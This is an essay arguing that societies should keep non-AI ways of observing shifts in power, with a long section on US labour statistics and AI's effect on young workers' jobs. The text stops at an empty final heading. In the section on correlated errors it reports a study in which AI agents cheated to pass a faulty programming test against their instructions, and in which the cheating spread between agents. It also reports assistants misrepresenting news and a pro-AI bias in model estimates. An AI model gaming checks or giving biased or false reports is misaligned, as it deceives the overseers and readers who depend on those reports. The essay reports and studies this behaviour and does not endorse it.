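# Keeping non-AI channels for observing shifts in societal power

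## Why keep ways of observing society that do not depend on AI

A non-AI channel is a way of learning about a society without relying on artificial intelligence. A reporter at a council meeting, an interviewer who asks a household who worked last week, an ethnographer's notebook and a court's file of sworn statements can all serve as one. Most of these institutions are much older than AI, but there is now a case for keeping some of them as a safeguard against it. If AI changes who has societal power, meaning the ability of people or groups to influence economic, political and cultural outcomes, and people learn about their society mostly through AI tools, those tools may hide the change.

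### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of the worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe how people could gradually lose influence over society through many small handovers to AI, without any takeover. Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns something abrupt, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or a system that seizes control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, buying, striking and suing, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Once AI can supply the labour and the thinking, these systems no longer depend on people. Deliberate control also weakens, since a strike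 has no force when nobody needs the strikers. Losing influence in one area then leads to losses in others, because whoever gains the income can pay for lobbying and for the films and articles that make the new arrangement look natural.

Such a shift would show up as a fall in workers' share of national income, and perhaps earlier as pay that stays flat while firms do well. In law, judges and officials would still sign decisions, but a model would draft them and few people could contest the reasoning. Governments that depended less on their citizens' work and taxes would have less reason to listen to those citizens. AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and ideas could spread without benefiting the people who hold them.

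Much of this would leave the outward forms of institutions unchanged. Britain's tax authority still collects in His Majesty's name, centuries after the monarch lost control over how the money is spent. Someone who looked only at titles and signatures would see no change.

### From an event to a reader's belief

A channel is the whole path from an event to a reader's belief about it, in five stages: recording, collecting, analysing, publishing and reading. Suppose an insurer brings in a model to decide disability claims. Its forty claims officers keep their jobs and titles, but they now confirm the model's recommendations. Power over several thousand claimants has moved from those officers to whoever sets the model's thresholds.

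The first step is to record what happens. One of the officers tells a survey interviewer what she does all day, an ethnographer watches her do it, or a rejected claimant swears a statement for a court. The first lasting trace of the event is the original record. AI can enter even at this step. A chatbot may conduct the interview, a transcription tool may turn the officer's talk into a tidy summary, or she may let an AI assistant fill in the form. When the records are later collected, software may flag those that look faulty and fill in the gaps.

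The shift could most easily be lost during analysis. A model that sorts job descriptions into occupations might give the officer the same occupation as last year, even though she described the change accurately. A reporter or statistical office then turns the results into an article or a table, perhaps from an AI draft, and a ranking algorithm determines how many people see it. Some people never open the article and instead ask an AI assistant what has been happening in insurance.

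In the strict sense, a non-AI channel uses no AI at any of these stages. In the weak sense, AI may do part of the work if people can redo every step it took from original records made by humans. The survey meets the weak definition if a person interviewed the officer and the statistical office kept her answer in her own words, because someone can then code her occupation again by hand. It doesn't meet the definition if a chatbot summarized her answer and nobody kept the original.

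The strict sense is getting hard to meet, if only because publishers don't control how people read. The weak sense is easier to meet, but it requires more than it seems to. Someone has to store the records, give outsiders access to them and occasionally redo the work, as election officials do when they check a machine count against a sample of paper ballots.

### The argument and its first two premises

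The argument for keeping non-AI channels has several steps, some firmer than others. AI may change who holds power, and AI tools may misreport the change. A second AI tool is a poor check on the first because different AI tools tend to be wrong about the same things. A channel whose errors have other causes can expose the mistake, so a society should keep some channels of that kind.

The researcher Tom Davidson disputes part of the gradual disempowerment scenario. In rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people want from it, or end with power in the hands of a few people. Davidson reasons that if AI does all the paid work, income will flow to the human owners of capital, who will keep shaping culture because they are the customers. Davidson also finds it hard to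 see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose out when truthful AI advisers could warn them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common to the gradual scenarios, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption.

One reply to Davidson is that property depends on courts and police, which AI would also come to run, and that an owner can keep legal title but lose control, as the British monarch did. Another is that if AI makes most of the culture, it will help shape buyers' tastes. It seems doubtful that anyone can settle this in advance.

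This dispute matters less to the argument for keeping non-AI channels than it seems, because a world in which a small elite owns the AI and everyone else has lost their bargaining power is already a very large shift in societal power. Davidson considers that outcome much more likely than the disempowerment of everybody. Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment for later, since people will understand a slow risk better as it unfolds and can respond then. That advice assumes people can see the risk unfold, so anyone who follows it has more reason than most to want channels that work.

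As for the second premise, it is easy to show that AI tools misreport things in general. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 media organisations in 18 countries judge how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the assistants misrepresented news in every language and on every platform. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the rates: 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, and 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy. It also reports that 7 per cent of online news consumers use assistants for news, and 15 per cent of those under 25. The tools were improving, however. The EBU reported that when the BBC repeated its own earlier test, the share of answers with significant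 problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

Random errors by AI would not hide a shift in power for long, because they do not all lean the same way. A consistent bias is more worrying, and *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found one that concerns AI itself. The models tested overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. This fits the usual argument a little awkwardly. A tool that overrates AI's standing might exaggerate a shift in power rather than hide it, though readers would be misled either way.

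AI tools can also reveal disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to search 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion seemed to become more common over the year to late 2025, and users rated those conversations higher than average.

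These findings do not flatter the product, even though two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. An AI-produced account therefore need not be comforting. However, the human check on Claude's ratings was fairly lenient. More than 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a person's rating, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, but outsiders cannot redo the classification because the conversations are private. The study therefore does not qualify as a non-AI channel, even in the weak sense.

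### What a second channel adds

Checking one AI tool against another is less useful the more often both are wrong about the same things.

Suppose that each of two channels misses a real shift with probability p. Give each channel a variable that equals 1 when it misses and 0 when it does not, and let r be the correlation between the two variables. Each variable has variance p(1−p), so their covariance is rp(1−p). The probability that both miss is the product of the separate probabilities plus the covariance:

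P(both miss) = p² + rp(1−p)

If each channel has a 20 per cent chance of missing a shift (p = 0.2) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss it 4 per cent of the time. At r = 0.5 the figure is 12 per cent, three times as high. At r = 1 it is 20 per cent, and the second channel adds nothing. Dividing these figures by p gives the probability that the second channel misses a shift when the first has missed it. This probability is p + r(1−p), which is 20 per cent at r = 0 and 60 per cent at r = 0.5.

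r rises when channels are prone to what engineers call common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share something. The 2011 tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a few more generators in the same basements would not have helped. Channels can share, for example, an underlying model, a supplier, or an owner with an interest in the result. Similarly, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's past resilience to its many parts having failure modes that did not coincide.

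The formula covers only misses. Adding channels also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of two independent channels raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years, at least one of them will do so in 19 per cent. When the channels disagree, somebody needs the original records to find out which is right.

### How far the errors of AI systems coincide

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports the measurement closest to r, from an experiment that used language models as forecasters. The experimenters marked each answer right or wrong and found an error correlation of 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between two different models. With p again at 0.2, the formula gives a joint miss of about 15 per cent for the two copies and about 10 per cent for the two different models.

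The experimenters also calculated that N such forecasters with pairwise correlation r carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent ones. Ten copies of one model are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to 2.2. At r = 0.40, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, or 2.5, however many forecasters are added. A market of ten honest copies scored 67.6 per cent, slightly below the 70.2 per cent of a single agent.

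Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so better tools may be worse checks on each other. When models graded other models, they overrated those weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

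Taking a majority vote among several AI models does not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

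Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) present serious counter-evidence in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They point out that two students working separately will also fail the same exam questions if those questions are hard. They reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the question's difficulty as well as on ability. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it turned slightly negative.

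A second experiment complicated the first. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues looked at them alone, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models for comparison. When the models in a group are too similar, the method counts a blind spot they share as a hard question. This makes monoculture hardest to measure where it is greatest, and Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation fits their main dataset.

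The joint-miss formula gives the same result whatever the reason two tools fail together, but the reason matters when choosing a remedy. If both tools miss a shift in power because it is hard to see, a human observer may miss it too, and a human channel would then add little.

All these studies compare models that answer separately, but when models work in a team, errors can also spread from one to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents that cheat to pass an automatic check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told the agent to report the problem if it could not finish honestly.

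When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could read a shared record, 94 per cent cheated if it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent if it held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had already accepted it.

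Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. It would be rash to generalize from these results to all AI teams. But if a statistical office had a team of agents code its survey answers and let them consult each other's accepted work, one agent's shortcut could spread to the whole team, and r within that stage would rise towards 1. A clerk who coded the same answers without seeing the shared record would not be influenced by the shortcut.

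### Human channels have faults of their own

Rich people own newspapers. Many households refuse to answer surveys, and courts hear mainly from those who can afford to sue. Political pressure can distort official statistics without any AI involvement, as it did with Argentina's inflation figures. If human channels are biased and partly controlled by the people whose power they should reveal, it is fair to ask what they can correct.

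A poor human channel can complement an AI tool better than a second AI tool does, if its failures have different causes. When two channels miss shifts at rates p and q, the probability that both miss the same shift is pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), where r is the correlation between their misses. If an AI tool misses 20 per cent of shifts and a human channel misses 50 per cent for unrelated reasons (r = 0), both miss 10 per cent of shifts. If the second channel is instead another AI tool that misses 20 per cent, and r = 0.5, both miss 12 per cent.

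The human channel's advantage is narrow, and it disappears if the channel's misses have a correlation of even 0.1 with the AI tool's. The channel therefore has to be truly separate from the tool, and a newspaper is no longer separate if its reporters do their research with the same assistant their readers use. Bias in itself does less damage than one might expect. A trade union and an employers' federation that both publish figures on working conditions will tend to overlook different things, and the correlation r between their misses may even be negative. If each missed 20% of shifts (p = 0.2) and r were −0.25, they would never miss the same shift.

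Whether human and AI errors really are separate is an open question, and the best evidence on it points both ways. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three companies' models, all since superseded, 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. (These correlations compare the size and direction of forecast errors, so they do not go straight into the joint-miss formula.)

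Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no more than one would expect if their accuracy were improving. That is mildly reassuring, though the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled.

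The other finding is that human forecasters' errors already followed the models' pattern from topic to topic before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, though this is based on only five topics. Models trained on human writing may well have learned human mistakes too, and a human channel would not catch those shared mistakes. The most helpful human channels are probably the ones that produce facts nobody had written down before, such as an interview or a day spent watching somebody work. A columnist's opinion of where society is heading is likely to help less, since the models were trained on thousands like it.

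Developers could instead try to build AI systems that fail separately. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explores how to train several accurate models on a single dataset while limiting the chance that all of them fail on the same case. Such methods might lower r considerably, but they would help less if the dataset itself is unrepresentative, because most models trained on it will then fail on the same cases. A truthful AI adviser of the kind Davidson imagines would be better still, but people would need a way to verify that it was truthful. To check its answers about who holds power, they would have to compare them with something it had not produced.

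Keeping non-AI channels protects evidence of errors, but people may still ignore that evidence or remain unpersuaded by it. Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for a future in which everybody loses power, while considering it less likely than rule by a few. In that future, most people come to prefer AI systems that play down what is being lost, and they ignore rigorous studies showing that those systems mislead them. Non-AI channels would still work, but hardly anyone would read their findings.

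There is a reason to keep some non-AI ways of observing society now, before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Although a society can pay to rehire reporters and interviewers later, it cannot recover records that nobody made. If no one asks an insurance claims officer this year who decides her cases, a researcher in 2036 will have only her job title, her salary and whatever the insurer's software logged.

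## Labor statistics and the dispute over AI's effect on jobs

Every month, US Census Bureau interviewers ask people in tens of thousands of households what work they did in a particular week. The government also asks employers how many people are on their payroll. The answers show whether employers still need people, and workers' bargaining power depends on that need. Since 2025, economists have argued over whether these figures already show that AI is taking work from young people. Their dispute is a fairly good test of how much human-collected data can settle.

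### From a doorstep to a jobs figure

The household survey is the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the main US agency for figures on work and prices. It uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Each month's sample has about 60,000 eligible households. A household takes part for four months, is left out for eight and returns for four more. An interviewer usually visits in the first month and telephones after that.

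The questions concern the week that includes the 12th of the month. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work that week counts as employed. People without work count as unemployed only if they were available for a job and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks, so somebody who has given up looking drops out of the unemployment rate. Statisticians weight the answers to match the population by age, sex, race and state. Each household that responds represents roughly 3,000 households.

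The monthly figure for "jobs added" comes from the employer survey, called Current Employment Statistics. About 120,000 businesses and public agencies report how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, along with hours and earnings. The BLS counts jobs here, not people, so someone with two employers is counted twice, and self-employed people are not counted. Once a year it corrects the count using the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. The correction can be large. In September 2025 the BLS announced that its March 2025 count was probably 911,000 jobs too high.

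The employer survey has no questions about workers' ages or occupations, so an economist studying young programmers, for example, needs the household survey or some other source.

### Occupation codes and the software that assigns them

The household interviewer asks what kind of work a person does and what their usual duties are, and types in the answer. For the CPS, clerks at a Census Bureau centre in Indiana have traditionally assigned each answer one of more than 500 occupation codes.

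Since 1994, interviewers in later months have read back the earlier description and asked whether the duties have changed. If the answer is no, the old code stays. This stops clerks from coding the same job in two ways and recording a career change that never happened, but it also makes the survey slow to register gradual change. The insurance claims officer whose decisions a model now makes may well say that her duties are the same, since she still handles claims. Even if she described the change in full, a human clerk would have to code her as a claims adjuster or examiner.

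Software already assigns the codes in some other surveys. The BLS began using machine learning in 2014 to code its survey of workplace injuries, in which employers describe each accident and the injured person's job. By 2019 the software was assigning more than 85 per cent of the codes. Alexander Measure, who developed it at the BLS, estimated that a later version made 39 per cent fewer errors than the human coding process. The Census Bureau also uses an automatic coder on its largest household survey, the American Community Survey, and clerks code the harder answers.

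Those surveys can still be non-AI channels in the weak sense if the agencies keep the original descriptions. The software seems to have improved the data on average, and the risk is with unfamiliar kinds of work. A program that learned from clerks' past decisions will tend to put a new job into the nearest old occupation consistently, whereas clerks might disagree with one another. The list of occupations the clerks use is also out of date, because the government revises it about once a decade and the current version dates from 2018. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* describes the same problem for jobs created by new technologies in general.

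### What the surveys show about bargaining power

Workers can refuse bad terms more easily if they can find another job, so the most useful official figures on their position are pay and the rates at which people find jobs, change jobs and quit. The CPS also measures union membership, which fell from 20.1 per cent of employees in 1983 to 9.9 per cent in 2024. Interviewers recorded this shift in power year by year.

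Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined the CPS with the BLS's survey of job openings. They found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates had fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. These workers had also changed activities within their jobs more often, and an earlier association between AI and faster wage growth had weakened. People in exposed work thus seem to have a harder time moving to new jobs while their current jobs are changing.

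None of this shows who makes the decisions at work. The Gallup Workforce Panel, a private survey, provides slightly more evidence. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses the panel's responses from more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. The share using AI frequently rose from under 10 per cent to over 27 per cent in that period. Among senior leaders it was just over 40 per cent, about twice the share among employees who manage nobody. It was nearly 46 per cent among people earning at least $180,000 and about 19 per cent among those earning under $48,000.

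Data on how often people use AI cannot show whether it is strengthening people who already have authority, because the claims officer would also count as a frequent user, although the model directs her more than she directs it. Makridis also found that frequent use was associated with more burnout where employees saw no clear AI strategy, and that a clear strategy offset most of the difference. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells employers advice on managing people and so stands to benefit from a finding that good management is important, though the finding may still be true.

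### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence of an effect on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. The study follows a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

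Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

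The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* gave a headline figure of 16 per cent, which allowed for shocks to individual firms. The current headline figure uses a simpler measure that does not. By that measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has since widened by 4 points.

This study also relies on AI, because its exposure scores come from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and in each of them young people's employment fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed group. Two of these measures, from 2018 and 2021, rest on ratings that people made before ChatGPT existed, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's scores. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the study in the same way because the payroll records are confidential. About 30 per cent of the sample had no job title, and the researchers filled in what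 they could from the same worker's other months.

Education is a bigger problem. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed groups is 18 per cent, but it halves to 9 per cent after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates, so exposure and education are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that they may be partly the same thing, since language models are best at the sort of knowledge that universities teach. But graduates whose courses suffered in the pandemic would produce a similar pattern.

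The timing is also hard to interpret. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to that group. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, so about 17 remain to be explained.

### Why the household survey shows so little

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from Yale University's Budget Lab, reached a much calmer conclusion from the Current Population Survey (CPS). It reported that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the past, and that the difference began before AI was widespread. It found no sign that exposure to AI was related to employment or unemployment. According to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), the pattern 33 months after ChatGPT's launch looked much like the early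 years of the personal computer and the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the Budget Lab's newer results as similar.

A common way to measure change in the occupational mix is a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(then)|

Here sᵢ is the share of all workers in occupation i. The index is the proportion of workers who would have to change occupations to restore the earlier mix.

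The payroll findings would barely move such an index. In ADP's records, 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups, so an 11 per cent fall in those groups removes about 6 per cent of the age group's jobs. Even if that age group made up a tenth of the workforce, D would rise by only about half a percentage point. Sampling error also raises the index, which counts only the size of differences, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which presents the same research, concedes that the method might miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. The two sets of results are therefore less contradictory than they look. Both rule out a collapse in employment, but only the payroll records are detailed enough to show a fall among young workers.

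The CPS includes too few young people to measure that fall reliably. At recent response rates, the survey reaches some 50,000 employed people a month, of whom perhaps 4,000 are aged 22 to 25. Suppose that 1,000 of these are in the most exposed group and another 1,000 in the least exposed. A count of n people has a random error of about 1/√n, or 3.2 per cent here. Comparing the growth of two groups takes four such counts, which doubles the error to 6.3 per cent, so the margin at the usual 95 per cent level is about 12 points in either direction. A gap of 19 per cent would be just detectable, but one of 10 per cent would not. Averaging over several months reduces the error less than it would with independent samples, because many of the same households answer each time.

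The much larger American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year, permits a better test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the payroll records for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll records but by 2.2 points in the survey, with a 95 per cent range from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead. The payroll figure is far outside that range, so chance alone does not explain the difference.

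The two sources nearly matched in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. Their disagreement was concentrated in education, health and public administration, where the payroll records showed a small gap of 7.4 points, while in the government survey the exposed group had pulled 24.5 points ahead. Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey's weights, the number of people each respondent represents, which shifted when the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration. In unweighted counts of respondents, the overall gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points.

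This is roughly how a second channel should work. A payroll company's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so its errors have little to do with those of a government survey. Comparing the two showed that the decline in white-collar industries is probably real, that the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country, and that the official weights should be rechecked.

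Administrative records support the payroll findings. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government files that link workers to employers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. Interest-rate shocks might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which somewhat weakens the AI explanation, because few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. The files do not record occupations, so the paper measures exposure for whole industries.

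### People who never got the first job

Studies conflict on whether unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, as it might if firms are hiring fewer beginners. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag had earlier found in the CPS that unemployment had risen less for more exposed workers.

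Comparisons of unemployment by occupation miss the people most likely to suffer from a freeze on hiring beginners. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one belongs to no occupation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, which have a similar gap because people generally need a work history before they can claim.

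Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this problem by studying recent graduates as a group, whether or not they had worked. CPS data for June to August 2026 showed no significant rise in their unemployment relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but there was still no significant increase relative to the comparison groups.

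*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The unemployment rate, the figure most people know, is a poor guide to whether young workers are doing worse. Neither a computer science graduate who waits tables nor one who has stopped looking for work counts as unemployed. An average across all subjects also dilutes any effect by including graduates in fields such as nursing and teaching.

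### Counting jobs that do not exist

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published a report that tried to estimate how many jobs firms had never created. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have about 33.4 million if employment had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average.

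Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on what would have happened otherwise, which survey interviews cannot measure. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, has also published an estimate twice as large. *Three Million Missing Jobs* takes the BLS's employer figures for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and extends their 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9 per cent a year. By early 2026, employment in these sectors was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below that trend.

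The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If 3 million jobs are 8 per cent of the expected total, that total is about 37.5 million. Assuming growth of 1.4 per cent a year instead of 1.9 lowers the expected total after six years by about 3 per cent, which reduces the shortfall by 1.1 million jobs. The years 2015 to 2019 were good ones, whereas the period from 2005 includes the financial crisis. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, although they also seem to cover somewhat different sets of jobs.

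Levanon has a reasonable answer to the most common objection, that technology firms overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. Information, the sector closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, which has kept widening. But the November report itself warned that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring might have contributed. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that the decline in these sectors started long before AI threatened jobs on a wide scale.

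The sponsors may also benefit from a large shortfall, which makes retraining look urgent and AI look powerful. RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training. Its anchor partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Nothing suggests that anyone distorted the figures, but readers who want an independent check will have to go back to the employer survey.

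### Whether AI is the cause

The figures so far show what happened to jobs but not why. The most direct evidence of what people do with AI at work comes from an AI company, Anthropic. Its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses Claude to match a sample of people's conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Claude also classifies the conversations as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the model. In the first report, 57 per cent of use was augmentation and 43 per cent automation, and computing and mathematics made up the largest share of use.

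When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the index to their payroll data, they found that young people's employment was about 10 per cent lower for each standard deviation of automation, where people delegate tasks to Claude. Augmentation, where people collaborate with Claude, had no significant effect. The researchers regard the fading of this pattern with age as their most direct evidence on the mechanism. Interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously lower employment in occupations with more automation while leaving those with more augmentation unaffected.

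As with the study by Sharma and colleagues, nobody outside Anthropic can redo Claude's classification. The human ratings that confirmed the exposure scores can't be used to check it, because they don't distinguish automation from augmentation. The index covers only Claude, whose users are not typical workers, and a conversation does not reveal the user's job, so a student who asks for a program looks much like a programmer who does. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) tries to address some of these problems with a measure called observed exposure, which gives more weight to work-related and automated use. Even so, a task can appear often in the index without any worker having lost it. If Claude tended to overstate how much of the work it had done, much as the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI jobs, the measured link between automation and lost jobs might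 be distorted in a direction that would be hard to determine.

Surveys of firms can also help test whether AI is the cause, since firms that adopt it should then cut junior hiring more than firms that don't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but found no link between changes within firms and whether the firm encouraged AI use. The update also cites Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work, most of the gap in the payroll data remained.

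The Danish result is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. A firm may stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work later, or because a competitor has already adopted it. Human interviewers could find out more by asking managers why they left a particular post empty. For now, it seems likely that young people's prospects in exposed white-collar work have worsened, and plausible that AI is part of the reason, though how large a part is unknown.

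### The state of the surveys

These surveys are in their worst condition in decades. The share of households answering the CPS fell from about 90 per cent in the early 2010s to about 68 per cent in 2025. Response to the employer survey fell from around 60 per cent before the pandemic to about 43 per cent.

A low response rate does harm only if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. If R is the response rate, the error in an average is:

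bias = (1 − R) × (average of those who answer − average of those who do not)

Suppose unemployment is one percentage point higher among people who do not respond to a survey than among those who do. The survey then understates unemployment by 0.1 points at a response rate of 90 per cent, and by 0.32 points at 68 per cent. Weighting can remove only the part of this error that follows known traits such as age. People with insecure work and several employers may be hard to reach because of how they work, and weighting by age and sex will not fully correct for that.

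The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey fell from nearly half of the households approached in the early 2010s to about 17 per cent in the summer of 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing the survey's estimates. It resumed publication in February 2024, without the label that marks fully reliable official statistics, and has repeatedly postponed the switch to a new survey that people can complete online. In late 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, compared the survey with tax records and estimated that it was missing about 930,000 workers. Economists using the survey to look for an effect of AI on employment would have had to contend with an error of that size.

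US statistics have also come under political attack. On 1 August 2025 the BLS lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000, largely because late replies from employers had come in. Within hours President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Career staff compile the numbers, and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. There is no sign that anyone has falsified US figures, as happened in Argentina, but future commissioners now know that they may be dismissed over an unwelcome revision.

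Two months later the federal government shut down, and interviewers did not collect the October household survey. Georgia CEO's *Nearly One-in-Four Workers 'Functionally Unemployed,' Says Ludwig Institute* (2026) notes that this also delayed private measures built on the same data. October is the first month without a US unemployment rate since the monthly series began in 1948. Employers still had their October payroll records when the government reopened, so the BLS collected that data late. It could not do the same for households, because people do not keep records of whether they looked for work in a given week.

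### What the surveys cost

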